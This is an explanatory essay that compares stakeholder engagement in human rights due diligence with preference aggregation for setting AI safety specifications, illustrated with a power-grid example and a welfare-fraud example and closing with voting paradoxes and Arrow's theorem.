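# Stakeholder engagement in human rights due diligence and preference aggregation for AI specifications

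## The two procedures and the dispute between them

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, tracks and accounts for the harm it does to human rights. As part of this process, the company is supposed to consult the people it could harm, especially the most vulnerable, which is called stakeholder engagement. Preference aggregation comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. People state what they want or will accept, and a fixed rule combines their answers into one result. Some AI researchers propose using such rules to decide what an AI system must and must not do.

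The two procedures respond to a similar problem. A small number of managers and engineers make decisions that mostly affect other people, who usually have no part in making them. Engagement brings those people into a conversation with the company, while aggregation collects a vote, a ranking or a number from each of them.

### Human rights due diligence

Human rights due diligence in its current form comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, then the UN's Special Representative on the subject, developed them over six years of research and consultation. *Frequently asked questions about the Guiding Principles*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), lists affected individuals and communities among those who took part, alongside companies, governments, lawyers and investors. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles unanimously on 16 June 2011.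 They cover states' duty to protect people against abuse by businesses, businesses' responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedy for people whom businesses have harmed.

Every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever its size, sector or location. The official commentary in the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the nonprofit Shift reproduces online, explains what due diligence involves. A company may include it in ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to rights-holders as well as risks to itself. It first identifies whom a planned activity could affect, which human rights are at stake and how the harm could occur. To assess this accurately, the company should consult potentially affected people directly and allow for language and other barriers. Where it cannot, it should consider reasonable alternatives, such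 as consulting independent experts or human rights defenders. It then acts on its findings, tracks whether the action worked and reports on it. If it cannot deal with every harm at once, it starts with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo.

The Principles are not a treaty and create no new obligations in international law. Legal liability remains largely a matter for national law. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, sets out a closely aligned process in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. These are also voluntary for companies, although governments have committed to promoting them. Anyone can bring a case against a company to a National Contact Point, an office that offers mediation and publishes a final statement but does not act as a court.

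The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies the process to companies that supply, build or use AI systems. The process has six steps: put responsible conduct into company policy, identify harms, stop or prevent them, track the results, communicate them, and provide or cooperate in remedy where appropriate. Companies should engage stakeholders at every step, and engagement is "meaningful" only if it is a two-way exchange, in good faith, before major decisions. The OECD also notes that governments are increasingly writing these expectations into law. National law may therefore require a company to follow a standard that is otherwise voluntary.

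The OECD defines stakeholders as any people or groups with rights or interests that a company's AI activities affect or could affect, along with their legitimate representatives. A rightsholder is a stakeholder whose human rights, not only interests, are at risk. Suppose a company plans to let an AI system run a regional electricity grid and decide whom to disconnect when supply runs short. A factory owner who would lose a day's production is a stakeholder, while a woman who depends on a ventilator at home is both a stakeholder and a rightsholder, because a long power cut could kill her.

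This difference matters when interests conflict. It may be reasonable to shut the factory for an afternoon so that a hundred shops can open, particularly if the owner receives compensation. The woman's claim is different. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which introduces a test of whether language models can recognise rights violations, contrasts preference aggregation with human rights law, whose force does not depend on what any individual or population prefers. The law permits limits on some rights, but a vote by the rest of the region to disconnect her street first because that was cheapest would not by itself remove her right to life.

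Writers on social choice often use the word "stakeholder" more loosely. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) use it for all affected actors, which can include the general public. They treat stakeholders as voters with preferences over a set of options, so the factory owner and the woman on the ventilator are both represented by their preferences. Bachmann and colleagues accept, however, that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight.

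### Specifications, and why someone must choose them

The grid can also illustrate the kind of AI safety research that has used aggregation. The aim of this research is to use three components to produce a mathematical guarantee that a system will stay within set limits.

- The world model is a formal description of the environment: the power lines, the generators and how often they fail, the way demand rises in cold weather.
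- The safety specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the grid, it might be that the chance of any district losing power for more than four hours in a given year stays below one in a thousand.
- The verifier checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification within the world model.

Such a guarantee depends entirely on its inputs. If the world model contains districts but no information about who lives in them, the operator can learn nothing about people on ventilators from a valid proof. The figures of four hours and one in a thousand are judgements about how much risk is acceptable, and for whom, and no one can derive them from the physics of the grid.

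The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, has committed £59 million to a programme to develop guarantees of this type. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, points out in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people most need to understand and audit these. She asks how choices about acceptable risk can be legitimate with respect to the stakeholders they affect. An earlier call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), invited work on societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against the number of people they kill. Safety assessors in nuclear energy and aviation already use these curves to manage acceptable risk. Adopting one for an AI system involves such a choice, because someone has to decide how often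 an accident that kills, say, ten people may occur.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of making an AI system obey given constraints from the normative problem of choosing those constraints, which a better verifier does not help solve. Experts in ethics could choose the constraints, but they could not simply show that their choice is correct, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and about whether there is a single right answer. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap. Advocates of democratic approaches hope to fill it by giving the people who will live with the constraints a say in them. Steingrüber and Baum are not convinced that this is enough on its own. They warn that a procedure may be democratic in name only, and they lean towards combining expert judgement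 with public participation.

Aggregation is one way to give people that say. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes disagreement over how AI systems should behave as a fundamentally unsolvable problem, but adds that many human institutions use voting as an acceptable way to resolve disagreements. Aggregation requires a preference profile, which is the list of all participants' stated preferences, and an aggregation rule, which is a fixed procedure for turning that profile into one collective choice. The rule could be a vote, a median or a sum of utilities (numbers for how much each person values an outcome).

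Suppose five residents each state the longest power cut they would accept, and their answers are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 11 hours. This list is the profile. Taking the median sets the limit at 3 hours, and taking the average sets it at 4. A rule that follows the most demanding participant sets it at 0, which the grid may be unable to deliver. If the woman on the ventilator answered 0, the company's choice of rule determines whether the limit is one she would accept.

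The choice of rule therefore involves a value judgment, and it has to be made before any preferences can be aggregated. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that equal weighting, consensus and max-min welfare (which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares) reflect different normative priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the rule itself may need participatory or institutional justification.

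The terms vary somewhat between papers. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study which options a society should consent to, rather than which single option should win. In their model, each participant reports a utility for every option and marks the options she finds acceptable. They call the list of utilities a "utility profile" and the rule that selects options a "solution concept". The rule may return several options, all of them or none.

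### Two senses of legitimacy

Supporters of both procedures appeal to legitimacy, a word with two easily confused meanings. A decision-maker or procedure has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for those affected, and perceived legitimacy if those affected believe it has that right.

*Political Legitimacy* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces an influential version of the belief-based sense of legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a regime is legitimate when the people under it have faith in it. In the normative sense, power is legitimate when it meets some standard, and philosophers have long disagreed about what that standard is. For John Locke, legitimacy depended on the consent of the governed. For Joseph Raz, an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by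 relying on their own judgement.

Stakeholder approval and the right to decide can each exist without the other. A grid operator might hold friendly, well-attended meetings that leave residents satisfied and still have no right to decide whose power to cut. Another might hold that right under a fair law even though most residents resent it.

Evidence about how people feel is therefore evidence about perceived legitimacy. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) varied whether participants could express their views in an interview and whether they could see how others voted, then asked them about the experience. Participants described the process as hollow when they could do neither. This finding is useful to anyone designing a consultation, but it cannot show whether the organiser had the right to decide.

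Legitimacy in either sense is different from good performance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief that power is rightfully exercised. His main example is social media. The platforms greatly widened access to speech and distribution, but the public still came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules. Similarly, an AI system could consistently meet its specification while people dispute who was entitled to write it. A legitimate process can also produce bad norms. *Position* (2026), which argues against aligning AI systems to aggregate preferences, observes that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms, and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process for making norms from the quality of the norms it produces.

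### The question in dispute

The dispute is over whether engagement with affected people gives a safety specification a legitimacy that a vote or a sum of utilities cannot, or whether engagement lacks a test, so that a company can carry it out, write it up favourably and never be shown to have failed.

The UN and the OECD are the main institutions that support engagement, chiefly because they consider it necessary for finding and preventing harm. The OECD adds that people who take part learn why a company decided as it did and may trust the process even when they disagree with the outcome. This is a claim about perceived legitimacy, and showing that participants have a right to decide would take further argument.

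The case for aggregation comes from social choice theorists. Dong and colleagues assume that the legitimacy of a collective decision ultimately depends on how well it represents and respects the input of the people it affects. They also require that, whenever their rule excludes an option, one can identify the voters or competing options responsible. Bachmann and colleagues value formal criteria because they reveal a procedure's shortcomings and allow systematic comparison with other procedures. The charge that engagement has no test comes from applying these theorists' standard to corporate consultation, which neither group was writing about.

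Abiri argues that good procedure inside a private company cannot by itself provide authorisation, meaning an act by which affected people, or a body entitled to speak for them, give someone the right to decide. He is writing about company rulebooks and appeal boards, but his argument seems to apply equally to a company's stakeholder meetings and to a poll that the company designs and runs, which makes it a problem for both camps.

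Few sources compare the two procedures directly. The UN and OECD standards contain no formula for combining what different people say in a consultation. Bachmann and colleagues mention participatory work with marginalised groups mainly to concede that their framework can help evaluate it but cannot replace it. ARIA has backed both approaches without making them compete. The six teams listed on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, include one under Markus Brill, a co-author of the paper by Dong and colleagues, on aggregating safety preferences, and one under Aviv Ovadya on deliberative specifications. Most of the available arguments therefore concern only one procedure, and applying them to the other is not always safe. For example, an argument about a company's talks with a few hundred neighbours of a power station may not hold for a survey that sets a risk threshold for millions of people.

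## The case for engaging the people at risk

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should keep talking with the people it could harm for as long as the risk lasts. It should hear from them when it first assesses the harm, when it checks whether its response worked, when it reports and when somebody complains. The fullest explanation is in *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide that the UN human rights office wrote in collaboration with John Ruggie.

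### Whom a company consults at each step

Under Principle 18, a company identifying harm should draw on human rights expertise, from inside or outside the firm, and consult meaningfully with potentially affected groups and other relevant stakeholders, in a way that suits its size and the nature of its work. According to the official commentary that Shift reproduces, the aim is to understand specific impacts on specific people. Those people always include the company's own employees, and may also include communities around its sites, workers at its suppliers, users of its products and participants in product trials. For example, a grid operator that consulted only householders would miss its own maintenance crews, who are sent out in storms.

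One assessment is rarely enough, so a company should repeat it before a new activity or major decision, when surrounding conditions change, and at intervals for as long as the activity lasts. Starting early helps because contract terms can determine for years how easy it will be to protect people. If the grid operator has already agreed with its software supplier that the system will minimise the cost of disconnections, it would have to renegotiate that agreement to act on residents' objections.

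Principle 19 then requires the company to act on its findings. In a large firm, the staff who assess harm often do not control the decisions that cause it, so they need to involve the departments that do. Principle 19 does not require the company to consult anyone outside it, but the United Nations guide recommends engaging directly with those affected when the right response is unclear, unless this would expose them to further abuse. People at risk therefore have a more secure role in identifying harm than in deciding how the company responds.

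Under Principle 20, which covers tracking, companies should use both numbers and qualitative evidence, and should gather feedback from sources that include the people affected. Numbers can mislead on their own. A fall in reports of safety breaches may mean that a workplace has become safer, but it may also mean that workers have lost faith in the reporting system or have been intimidated. People may also distrust a company's own measurements, such as those of its pollution. The UN human rights office suggests that the company and the community agree on a third party to do the measuring, or investigate jointly, with an expert the community has chosen or with trained community members.

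Under Principle 21, a company should be ready to explain to outsiders how it deals with harm, particularly when affected people or their representatives raise concerns. If its work carries a risk of severe harm, it should report formally. It has to give enough information for others to judge whether its response is adequate, but it need not publish every problem it finds. A meeting may suit a small community better than a written report. When people need information for their own safety, the company should give it to them quickly, without waiting for them to ask. Before the next shortage, for example, the operator should tell the woman on the ventilator that it has moved her street up the disconnection list.

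Principle 29 adds a grievance mechanism, a channel through which affected people can complain to the company and seek remedy. It also covers complaints that do not allege a breach of human rights, such as those about noise, dust or jobs, partly because people whom a company persistently ignores may see disruption as the only way to get its attention.

Principle 31 lists what makes a complaints channel effective. People must know about it, trust it and be able to use it. They need a clear procedure with a rough timetable, fair access to information and advice, and updates on their case. Outcomes must be compatible with human rights, and the company should learn from complaints. If the company runs the channel itself, it should also consult the intended users on the design and settle complaints through dialogue. Where trust is low, the human rights office recommends that representatives of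 the company and the affected groups oversee the channel together.

A complaints channel cannot replace earlier engagement. If a company offers nothing else, people may conclude that it wants to hear from them only once they have a serious problem. A company also should not use the channel to weaken trade unions or to stop people from going to court.

The Principles are weaker when the company and the complainant disagree. A company that accepts it has caused harm should find out what the people affected would consider an effective remedy, such as an apology, compensation or a change of practice. If they cannot agree on one, they might need a mediator or a court. But if the company denies that it caused the harm, under the Principles it need not provide a remedy until a court or similar body requires it to.

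### When direct consultation is impossible

Many small and medium-sized companies cannot consult people directly because of the cost or the distance. In *The report of the Working Group on the issue of human rights* (2018), a United Nations group of experts on business and human rights accepts that security concerns can also prevent direct consultation, and that credible non-governmental organisations can then be useful proxies. A company can also turn to independent experts, trade unions and anyone else who can legitimately convey the likely views of those affected. A small company can at least run a simple complaints channel. But being small is not a sufficient excuse. According to the official commentary, some small companies can do severe harm, and their precautions have to match it.

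Someone consulted in place of the people at risk will lack some of the information those people have. An advocate for disabled people could warn a grid operator that some residents need electricity to breathe, but she probably could not say how long one woman's backup battery lasts, or whether a neighbour could lend that woman a generator.

The human rights office advises companies that can reach the people they affect not to leave the conversation entirely to outside consultants. A company that relies only on consultants is less able to understand those people or build trust with them. Where there is a history of distrust, a neutral third party may still be needed to start the talks.

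### What makes engagement meaningful

Principle 18 uses the word "meaningful", which the OECD has defined. Under its definition, companies must hold a two-way exchange with stakeholders in good faith before major decisions, be responsive to their views, and give them timely, truthful and complete information. The OECD's AI guidance takes this definition from its general due diligence guidance (OECD, 2018), which covers companies of all sizes and sectors. The OECD consulted widely on the general guidance, with a public consultation on a revised draft in February 2017 and an advisory group of stakeholders from June of that year.

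Each condition rules out something that a company might otherwise call consultation. The requirement that engagement be two-way rules out a presentation at which residents may only listen. It also seems to rule out a questionnaire if residents never get answers to their own questions. If the OECD's standard applied to preference aggregation, which it was not written for, a poll would fail this condition unless the organisers also explained the options and replied to objections.

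A company that consults people only to record having done so is not acting in good faith. In 2018, the United Nations Working Group criticized human rights assessments that companies carried out to tick a box, without meaningfully engaging vulnerable groups or critics such as human rights defenders. Inviting critics to speak in order to identify them would also be bad faith, and the Working Group asks companies to consider the risks these critics face. Good faith is the hardest condition for an outsider to check because it concerns the company's intentions.

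A company that listens sincerely is still not responsive if what it hears has no effect on what it does and it gives no reason. Responsiveness does not require the company to do what people ask. If residents want no power cuts and the grid cannot deliver that, the operator could be responsive by showing them why and changing what it can, such as the order in which it disconnects streets.

Under the requirement for timely, truthful and complete information, a company cannot ask people to comment on a system while concealing how often it has failed in tests. The human rights office says reports on a specific harm should contain all the facts people need to make informed decisions about their own interests. The OECD limits the demand for completeness by accepting commercial confidentiality and intellectual property as legitimate barriers to some disclosure, but it still expects companies to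 make good-faith efforts to communicate within those limits.

The last condition, on timing, requires consulting people before the important choices are made. A meeting about the wording of the customer leaflet does not count if the grid operator has already fixed its limits on power cuts and paid for a proof that the system meets them. A single early meeting is not enough either, because AI systems can change quickly after release and the OECD wants engagement to continue throughout a system's life.

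### The OECD's guidance on AI

The OECD released its due diligence guidance for AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The guidance covers the whole supply chain, and AI can affect people long before anyone uses the finished system. Developers may train a system on someone's private data or creative work. Workers label the data, sometimes in harmful conditions, and communities may live with the effects of the data centres. Once in use, the system may monitor employees or help a government decide who receives a service. The OECD therefore suggests that companies involve stakeholders in discussing what a product is for, designing it, choosing and checking the data, training and testing it, and evaluating it after release.

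| Step | Examples of engagement that the OECD suggests |
|---|---|
| 1. Policy | Write and review policies with the active participation of stakeholders, including workers and trade unions. Draw up a plan that lets stakeholders monitor how the company carries out due diligence. |
| 2. Identifying harm | Consult people before and during projects that may affect them. Consider letting some of them take part in system tests or review them. Discuss which risks to deal with first. |
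| 3. Preventing harm | Work out the response with the people at risk. Seek stakeholders' views on system requirements before deployment. Let people report problems and appeal against outcomes. |
| 4. Tracking | Check whether engagement is timely, accessible, appropriate and safe. Ask affected communities whether the system is performing better or worse. |
| 5. Communicating | Give people at risk the relevant information in a timely, culturally sensitive and accessible way. Publish how the company involves stakeholders. |
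| 6. Remedy | Provide or cooperate with channels through which people can complain. Consult stakeholders when offering a remedy directly. |

These are examples rather than requirements, and the OECD notes that not all of them will suit every situation. At the third step, the examples go further than Principle 19 because a company would consult people about what to do as well as what might go wrong.

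Some of the OECD's suggestions come close to choosing a safety specification, although it was not writing about specifications that a verifier could check. It suggests that stakeholders might comment on system requirements, such as a requirement to respect users' privacy. It also advises companies to set thresholds between low, medium and high risks in the same step in which they develop policies with stakeholders. Applied to the grid, this would give residents some influence over the limits of four hours and one in a thousand. The OECD does not explain how to express a requirement such as respect for privacy in mathematics, or which threshold to adopt if residents disagree. It lists mathematical guarantees as one way to identify risks to a system's robustness and security. The same list includes consultation with the people at risk, so a company that has a proof would still have reason to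 consult them.

Companies should give priority to the stakeholders most likely to be affected and make special efforts to reach those most vulnerable to harm. The OECD largely leaves the form of these efforts to the company. In its general advice on consultation, the UN human rights office mentions barriers of language, culture and gender, imbalances of power, and the risk that some people will be missed unless the company seeks them out. An evening meeting in a town hall would be of little use to the woman on the ventilator, so the operator might have to visit her at home. For Indigenous Peoples, the OECD also refers companies to its guidance on free, prior and informed consent, a stronger standard than consultation.

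The OECD admits that all this may not be feasible for a very large company with hundreds of AI systems. Such a company might engage people at a higher level and pass the lessons on to its product teams. Engagement on a specific product may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts. Small companies may lack the resources, and AI development is so fast that there may not be enough suitable stakeholders to keep up. Those who are available may know little about AI, and the OECD hopes companies will address this through education and clear communication.

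Accepting higher-level engagement is a large concession, because Principle 18 concerns specific impacts on specific people and such engagement can produce only general lessons. A developer might learn from a disability organisation that power cuts endanger people who rely on medical equipment, and pass this on to everyone who works on energy products. That is useful, but nobody would have asked what a particular district needs. A power grid would probably still qualify for closer attention, since the OECD's examples of potentially high-risk uses include critical infrastructure where health and safety are at stake. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because its developer may not know who will use it or for what.

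Groups that represent affected people at the OECD have given the guidance a mixed reception. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the emphasis on engagement at every step, but criticises the guidance for not listing the many harms that AI can do. The OECD chose not to favour any particular set of risks so that the text would not go out of date. However, a list would have helped companies planning a consultation decide whom to invite.

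According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD's Trade Union Advisory Committee wanted the guidance to mention the importance of stakeholders monitoring risks and taking part in decisions about how to reduce them. The complaint about monitoring seems only partly fair, because the OECD does suggest a plan that lets stakeholders monitor the company's due diligence. The complaint is stronger when it comes to decisions, because the OECD recommends consulting people about the response but leaves the choice to the company.

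### Ruggie's argument

The 2012 guide explains the reasons for this consultation most clearly. According to the UN human rights office, it reflects Ruggie's public reports and speeches, and Ruggie wrote in a preface that he hoped it would keep later work true to the original intent of the Principles. Its argument is spread over several answers to common questions but can be put together in four steps.

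The first reason to engage the people at risk is that, under the Guiding Principles, the company itself assesses the harm, decides on a response, measures the results and writes the report. The United Nations guide recommends outside feedback partly because of the bias that can arise "when those being measured do the measuring". Even an honest company can have this bias. If a construction firm rewards its managers only for speed, they have little reason to notice that they are harming a village. The UN Working Group found in 2018 that companies often confused risks to people with risks to the business, and dealt with problems that were easy or in the news before the most serious ones.

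The people who suffer a harm know things about it that the company does not. The human rights office describes a company that damages land which an Indigenous community owns but does not farm. The company may see a minor loss of property that it could make good with money or other land, but the land may be central to the community's culture and beliefs. In another example, managers change a factory's shift hours for sensible reasons, without realising that the new hours clash with some workers' childcare or religious practice. The office thinks that companies often discover such problems only when they talk to the people concerned.

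These examples make it plausible that a well-meaning company would miss serious harm, but they do not show how often this happens or that affected people are always right. The office acknowledges that people may disagree, even within one group, about which impacts matter most. Some harms are also hard for the victims to see. Someone treated unfairly by a credit-scoring system may never find out, and a consultation would not reveal the problem unless the company first shared its data. The argument requires only that affected people have relevant knowledge the company lacks.

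The third step is that affected people have a claim to be heard. The office reasons that every person is entitled to be treated with dignity, so due diligence must involve a relationship between a company and the people it may affect. A critic could reply that a company respects people's dignity well enough by not harming them, whether or not it talks to them. This reply is strongest where a company can avoid the harm completely, but in a shortage the grid operator has to put somebody at risk. If it decides how much danger the woman on the ventilator will face without giving her a chance to object, it treats her as a quantity to manage, even if the risk it chooses is reasonable.

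Scrutiny by affected people makes a company's self-regulation answerable to people outside the company. Companies are used to answering to their shareholders, but the UN human rights office argues that harm to human rights raises wider questions of public interest, so a company also has to be able to account for its conduct to outsiders. Affected people can contradict its assessment, dispute its account of whether things have improved, and complain if it does nothing.

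This conclusion is sound if "answerable" means that the company has to face informed questions from the people it affects, but too strong if it means that they can make the company change course. Under the guide, a company may decide that a critic lacks legitimacy and choose not to reply, unless the law requires a response. It may also dispute that it caused the harm. The official commentary uses the more cautious phrase "a measure of transparency and accountability", and it treats courts and other state bodies as the foundation of any system of remedy. Engagement therefore works best within a wider system in which somebody else can compel the company to act.

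### Better decisions and decisions that are owed

The argument contains two claims. One is that engagement leads to better decisions, because the company learns about harms it would have missed. The other is that the company owes engagement to the people it puts at risk, whether or not it learns anything. The UN and the OECD usually make these claims together, so it is easy to overlook how much the claims differ in their implications.

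Suppose the grid operator already has accurate medical records, knows the life of every backup battery and can predict what each resident would say at a meeting. If the only purpose of engagement is to improve decisions, the operator can cancel the meeting, but if it owes residents a hearing, it still has to explain its plan and answer them. An expert proxy who supplies the right facts can also replace the people at risk if the only aim is a better decision, but she is a second-best option, for when the company cannot reach them, if they are owed a hearing.

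The claim that engagement leads to better decisions is empirical, and these documents offer little evidence for it beyond plausible examples and practitioners' experience. In 2018 the United Nations Working Group considered direct consultation the best way to identify people's concerns, but said more work was needed to evaluate the actual effects of companies' emerging practices. If some consultations turned out to make no difference to the harm done, companies would have a reason, on this argument, to drop them or run them differently.

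The claim that companies owe engagement to the people at risk does not depend on such results, but it is hard to reconcile with the exceptions. If people are entitled to a hearing, it is not obvious why they should lose it because the company is small or has hundreds of products. The UN and the OECD could reply that nobody can owe what is impossible, but a large developer that finds it impractical to engage people on each product has usually chosen to release that many products. In some places the law already entitles people to engagement, and the OECD gives the example of patients' consent to the use of AI in their care.

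The OECD also makes a commercial case. Talking to people early can save money, reveal customers' real needs and make a product easier to sell. A healthcare developer, for instance, might discover that doctors and patients care more about understanding a system's output than about a small gain in accuracy. These benefits may persuade managers, but they give companies more reason to talk to customers than to people who will never buy the product. The UN Working Group insists that the responsibility to carry out due diligence applies whether or not there is a business case for it.

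The two claims lead to different tests for a safety specification. If the purpose of engagement is a better decision, the operator should be able to name something in the specification that it would have got wrong without the residents, such as a shorter limit on power cuts for homes with medical equipment. If engagement is owed to residents, the operator could keep its original limit and still have done its duty, provided it told them the truth, was willing to change its mind and gave them a proper answer.

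## The case for aggregating stated preferences

A company that has consulted people about a risk still has to turn their conflicting answers into one limit. Supporters of aggregation want the company to choose a rule for doing this in advance and make it public. They argue that some rule will resolve the disagreement whether or not anyone writes it down. If the rule is explicit, outsiders can inspect it and mathematicians can prove what it will and will not do.

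### Hidden rules

The clearest evidence of hidden rules comes from chatbot training. Developers commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. They use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. When people disagree, the standard method treats the disagreement as noise around a single correct view.

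Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count ranks an option by how often voters prefer it to another option drawn at random. It favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate. If developers first reduce people's choices to a majority verdict on each pair of answers, the result is instead Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many of these pairings they win. The match with the Borda count is exact only under ideal conditions, but real training also has to combine conflicting judgements into one score.

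Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, conclude that developers should choose the aggregation rule deliberately. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers to questions of fact, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. These are predictions about training AI systems, not about a company's talks with its neighbours.

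The argument also applies to those talks. Suppose a manager hears sixty people ask for one limit and forty ask for a stricter one, and then picks a number. Her choice resolves the disagreement, but nobody else can tell whether she would have picked the same number if the split had been reversed. A defender of engagement could fairly reply that she was weighing reasons, and that one person's good reason may rightly count for more than sixty votes. But the participants still cannot predict how their answers will affect the result. The manager owes them an explanation of how she reached her number, though it need not be a formula.

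### From participants to a verified system

An invented example shows how aggregation would work. A government agency uses an AI system to pause benefit payments that appear fraudulent. The agency wants to limit the wrongful-pause rate, which is the share of legitimate claims that the system pauses. A stricter limit protects claimants but will probably let more fraud through.

The agency first chooses the participants. If it cannot ask everyone the system affects, it can draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect or appoint others to answer for them. Conitzer and colleagues point out that chatbot developers have often relied instead on workers they recruit through online platforms. Someone else has to represent those who cannot easily state a preference, such as small children. In this example, the agency asks 100 people: 60 taxpayers who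 claim no benefits, 30 claimants and 10 disabled claimants.

The agency then fixes the options. Only an option on the list can win, so whoever writes the list has power over the result before anyone votes. The agency has to decide what to measure, such as the rate of wrongful pauses or how long they last, and then what values to allow. Bachmann and colleagues suggest electing a small set of measures by a method that represents different groups fairly, then using a median to set the threshold for each. They know of no method that chooses measures and thresholds together.

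Even harmless-looking changes to the list of options can change the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If somebody lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of the vote. Near-duplicates are common among chatbot answers. Some voting rules are provably immune to this problem, but the Borda count is not.

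To elicit preferences, the agency needs a question that people find natural to answer, that reveals what they value, and that produces answers the rule can use. Written comments meet the first two conditions but are hard to use in a formula, although Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a language model might convert them into ratings. The agency instead asks each respondent for the highest wrongful-pause rate she would accept. The taxpayers answer 5%, the claimants 2% and the disabled claimants 0.5%.

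The agency applies its rule to these answers and obtains a limit, L. It can then write the safety specification as a statement about probability:

P(pause | legitimate claim) ≤ L

In words, the probability that the system pauses a legitimate claim must not exceed L. This does not specify whether the limit applies to all legitimate claims together or to each group's claims separately. Suppose disabled people make a tenth of the legitimate claims. The system could wrongly pause 5% of theirs and none of anyone else's, and still meet an overall limit of 0.5%. If the disabled respondents meant that they would accept at most 0.5% for disabled claimants, the agency has to write a separate limit for that group.

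Finally, developers look for mathematical evidence, called a certificate, that the system meets the specification. In Ammann's plans for ARIA's programme, AI handles the difficult task of finding certificates, and a small, trusted program checks them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends stress-testing the specification as well, because one that works well in tests may reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances.

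### Three rules and three limits

To find the median, the agency puts the 100 answers in order and takes the midpoint of the 50th and 51st. Both are 5%, so the limit is 5%. If each respondent prefers limits closer to her own answer, no other limit can beat the median in a majority vote between the two.

A utilitarian chooses the limit x that gives the largest total utility:

W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

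Here uᵢ(x) is the value of limit x to respondent i. This rule never selects an option if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, because the other option would have a higher total. It also accounts for how strongly people feel. However, it requires utilities that are comparable between people, and the agency has collected only percentages.

The agency must therefore assume how much a respondent loses as the limit moves away from her answer. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the total is highest at the mean:

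(60 × 5 + 30 × 2 + 10 × 0.5) / 100 = 3.65

If each person's loss is proportional to the distance between the chosen limit and the one they prefer, total utility is highest at the median preference, 5%. Two utilitarians who agree on the rule and the survey data could still recommend different limits if they make different assumptions about how the loss grows with distance.

Under a unanimity rule, the agency adopts the loosest limit that everyone accepts:

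L = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) = 0.5

Setting the limit at the lowest answer guarantees that nobody has to live under a looser limit than she said she would accept, but a single answer of 0 could force the agency to switch the system off.

| Rule | Limit | Respondents who accept it | Wrongful pauses allowed per 100,000 legitimate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 60 | 5,000 |
| Mean | 3.65% | 60 | 3,650 |
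| Unanimity | 0.5% | 100 | 500 |

The third column is based on the assumption that anyone who accepts one rate also accepts any lower one. All three rules use the same answers, so whether the system may wrongly pause 500 claims or 5,000 depends only on the choice of rule. Choosing the mean of 3.65% over 5% would not satisfy any more respondents, because nobody who rejects 5% accepts 3.65%. If the agency instead adopted the highest rate that at least two-thirds of respondents accept, the limit would be 2%.

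An official who can guess the answers can therefore choose the rule that gives the result they want. Publishing the rule before the survey helps, but the official may already know roughly what people think. The official can also influence the result by choosing whom to survey. If the sample had 45 taxpayers, 40 claimants and 15 disabled claimants, and each group gave the same answers as before, the median would fall from 5% to 2%.

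Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide how much weight each group should have. Such a council could also choose the aggregation rule, but its members might disagree too and would then need another rule to settle their disagreement. Aggregation cannot remove this regress, and its supporters can reasonably claim only that people can see which choice they need to challenge when the rule is explicit.

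### What the theorems rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship can meet four conditions one might want from a rule for combining people's rankings. In a dictatorship, the group's ranking always follows the strict preferences of one particular person. The first two conditions are that the rule must work for any rankings that people submit, and must produce a complete and consistent ranking for the group. The third is that if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The fourth is that the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two options, whatever they think of C.

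In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Three respectable, well-studied voting methods pick different winners. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest of the three majorities, puts B first.

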